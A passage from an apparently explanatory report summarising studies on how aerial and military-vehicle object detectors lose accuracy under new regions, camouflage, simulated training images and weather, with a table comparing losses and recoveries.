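*More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) reports that, on real drone pictures, detectors also did worse from higher up but did better looking straight down than at an angle of 30 degrees. It attributes the better results to objects hiding one another less when seen from directly above. A vertical view is therefore not harder in itself. The Air Force's missile detector, which failed after a switch to a vertical view, more likely failed because the new view differed from its training images or because of the other changes in that test.

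### A new region

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory trained four detectors to find cars in aerial pictures of Selwyn, New Zealand, and tested them on pictures of Utah with the same resolution, 12.5 centimetres per pixel (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025, *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*). The detectors' average precision in Utah was between 53 and 63, at least 25.7 points lower than when the same four detectors were trained on Utah pictures.

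The vehicles differed as well as the background. The New Zealand pictures mainly showed town cars on regular streets, while the Utah pictures showed more off-road vehicles on sand and rock. More training data did not reliably help. Training on a public collection with about twice as many labelled vehicles improved one detector's score in Utah and worsened the scores of the other three.

Fang's team then used an image generator to produce artificial pictures that imitated pictures of Utah. This required real Utah pictures, but people only had to mark whether each contained a car, which is much quicker than marking every car's position. Detectors trained on the artificial pictures scored between 69 and 75 on real ones, closing no more than 22% to 63% of the gap, depending on the detector. The approach could shorten the labelling that delayed Maven's retraining in Ukraine, but an army would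 still need photographs of the region.

### Camouflaged vehicles

The experiment closest to a military task comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues trained the GroundingDINO detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They tested it on real photographs of seven of those types, with and without camouflage. Average precision, measured here under a stricter rule for placing the boxes, fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it.

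The vehicles were close to the camera and mostly easy to see. The main difficulty was telling similar types apart, such as one tracked howitzer from another, when branches or netting covered the details. Performance could drop more for distant vehicles, which the detector would also have to find.

The team used an image-editing model to paint camouflage onto training pictures, so the detector learned from camouflaged vehicles without real photographs of them. Its score on real camouflage rose to 69.9, with no loss on uncamouflaged vehicles. When the team instead covered parts of the training pictures with plain black bars, the score rose to 62.6. Training on partly hidden vehicles was therefore enough for almost half of the improvement, and the rest came from realistic camouflage.

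The edited pictures raised the score for foliage camouflage from 54.1 to 74.2, but lowered it from 75.4 to 70.9 for multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. The editing model had not learned what multi-spectral camouflage looked like. After the team tuned the model on 14 examples and used more of its pictures, that score rose to 79.8.

### Training on simulated pictures

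Developers who can't photograph enough enemy vehicles can render them from 3D models. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026), an earlier TNO study, compared detectors trained on rendered images and real photographs, testing them on real photographs of 15 types of military vehicle. A detector trained only on rendered images, 150 of each type, had an average precision of 26.6. One trained on just 24 real photographs of each type scored 83.1, and one trained on both scored 87.9.

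Testing on rendered images can hide a detector's weakness on real ones. *Points, Not Pixels* (2026) trained detectors to find oil storage tanks in overhead images. The one trained only on rendered images scored 97 on other rendered images but 61 on real ones. A detector trained on real images scored 88 on real ones, with or without rendered images added to its training. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes such gaps to differences in the objects' appearance, the sensor, the surroundings and the composition of the scene.

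### Which changes cost most

The next table shows each loss as a share of the original score. The last column shows how much of the loss the researchers recovered by retraining, blending weights or changing the threshold.

| Change | Score lost | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Low light, drone pictures | 100% | 21% |
| Very low contrast, thermal | 100% | 11% |
| Dust, drone pictures | 93% | Not tried |
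| Snow, thermal | 86% | 65% |
| Simulated training pictures only, military vehicles | 68% | All, by adding real ones |
| Fog, thermal | 46% | 79% |
| Camouflage | 34% | 44% |
| Simulated training pictures only, storage tanks | 31% | All, by adding real ones |
| New region | At least 29% | At most 22–63% |
| Fog, ordinary photographs | 6% | None |
| Rain, drone pictures | 4% | Not tried |

The order is only approximate because the studies used different measures and each chose how strong to make its disturbances. Fog reduced performance by 46% on one set of thermal pictures, but by only 5% on another, to which Medeiros and colleagues applied a milder version. The comparison between dust, smoke and rain is firmer because it comes from one detector and one set of pictures, but the strongest rain setting may not be as severe as the strongest dust setting.

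As Higdon warned in 2001, tests of one change at a time don't show how several changes combine. All these detectors also learned from public or specially collected images, while military developers may have more and better pictures of the vehicles their software must recognize. Fielded software could therefore lose less performance than these detectors did, or it could lose more if it has to run on a drone's small processor. The experiments with military vehicles used still photographs rather than video from a moving drone, and did not test whether a detector could tell a working tank from a wreck.

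None of the experiments included an enemy who adapted to the detector. The crews in TNO's photographs, for example, had not arranged their netting to defeat it. Averaging over 17 disturbances also gives each one equal weight, but an enemy who learned that a detector found nobody at dusk could choose to move then.
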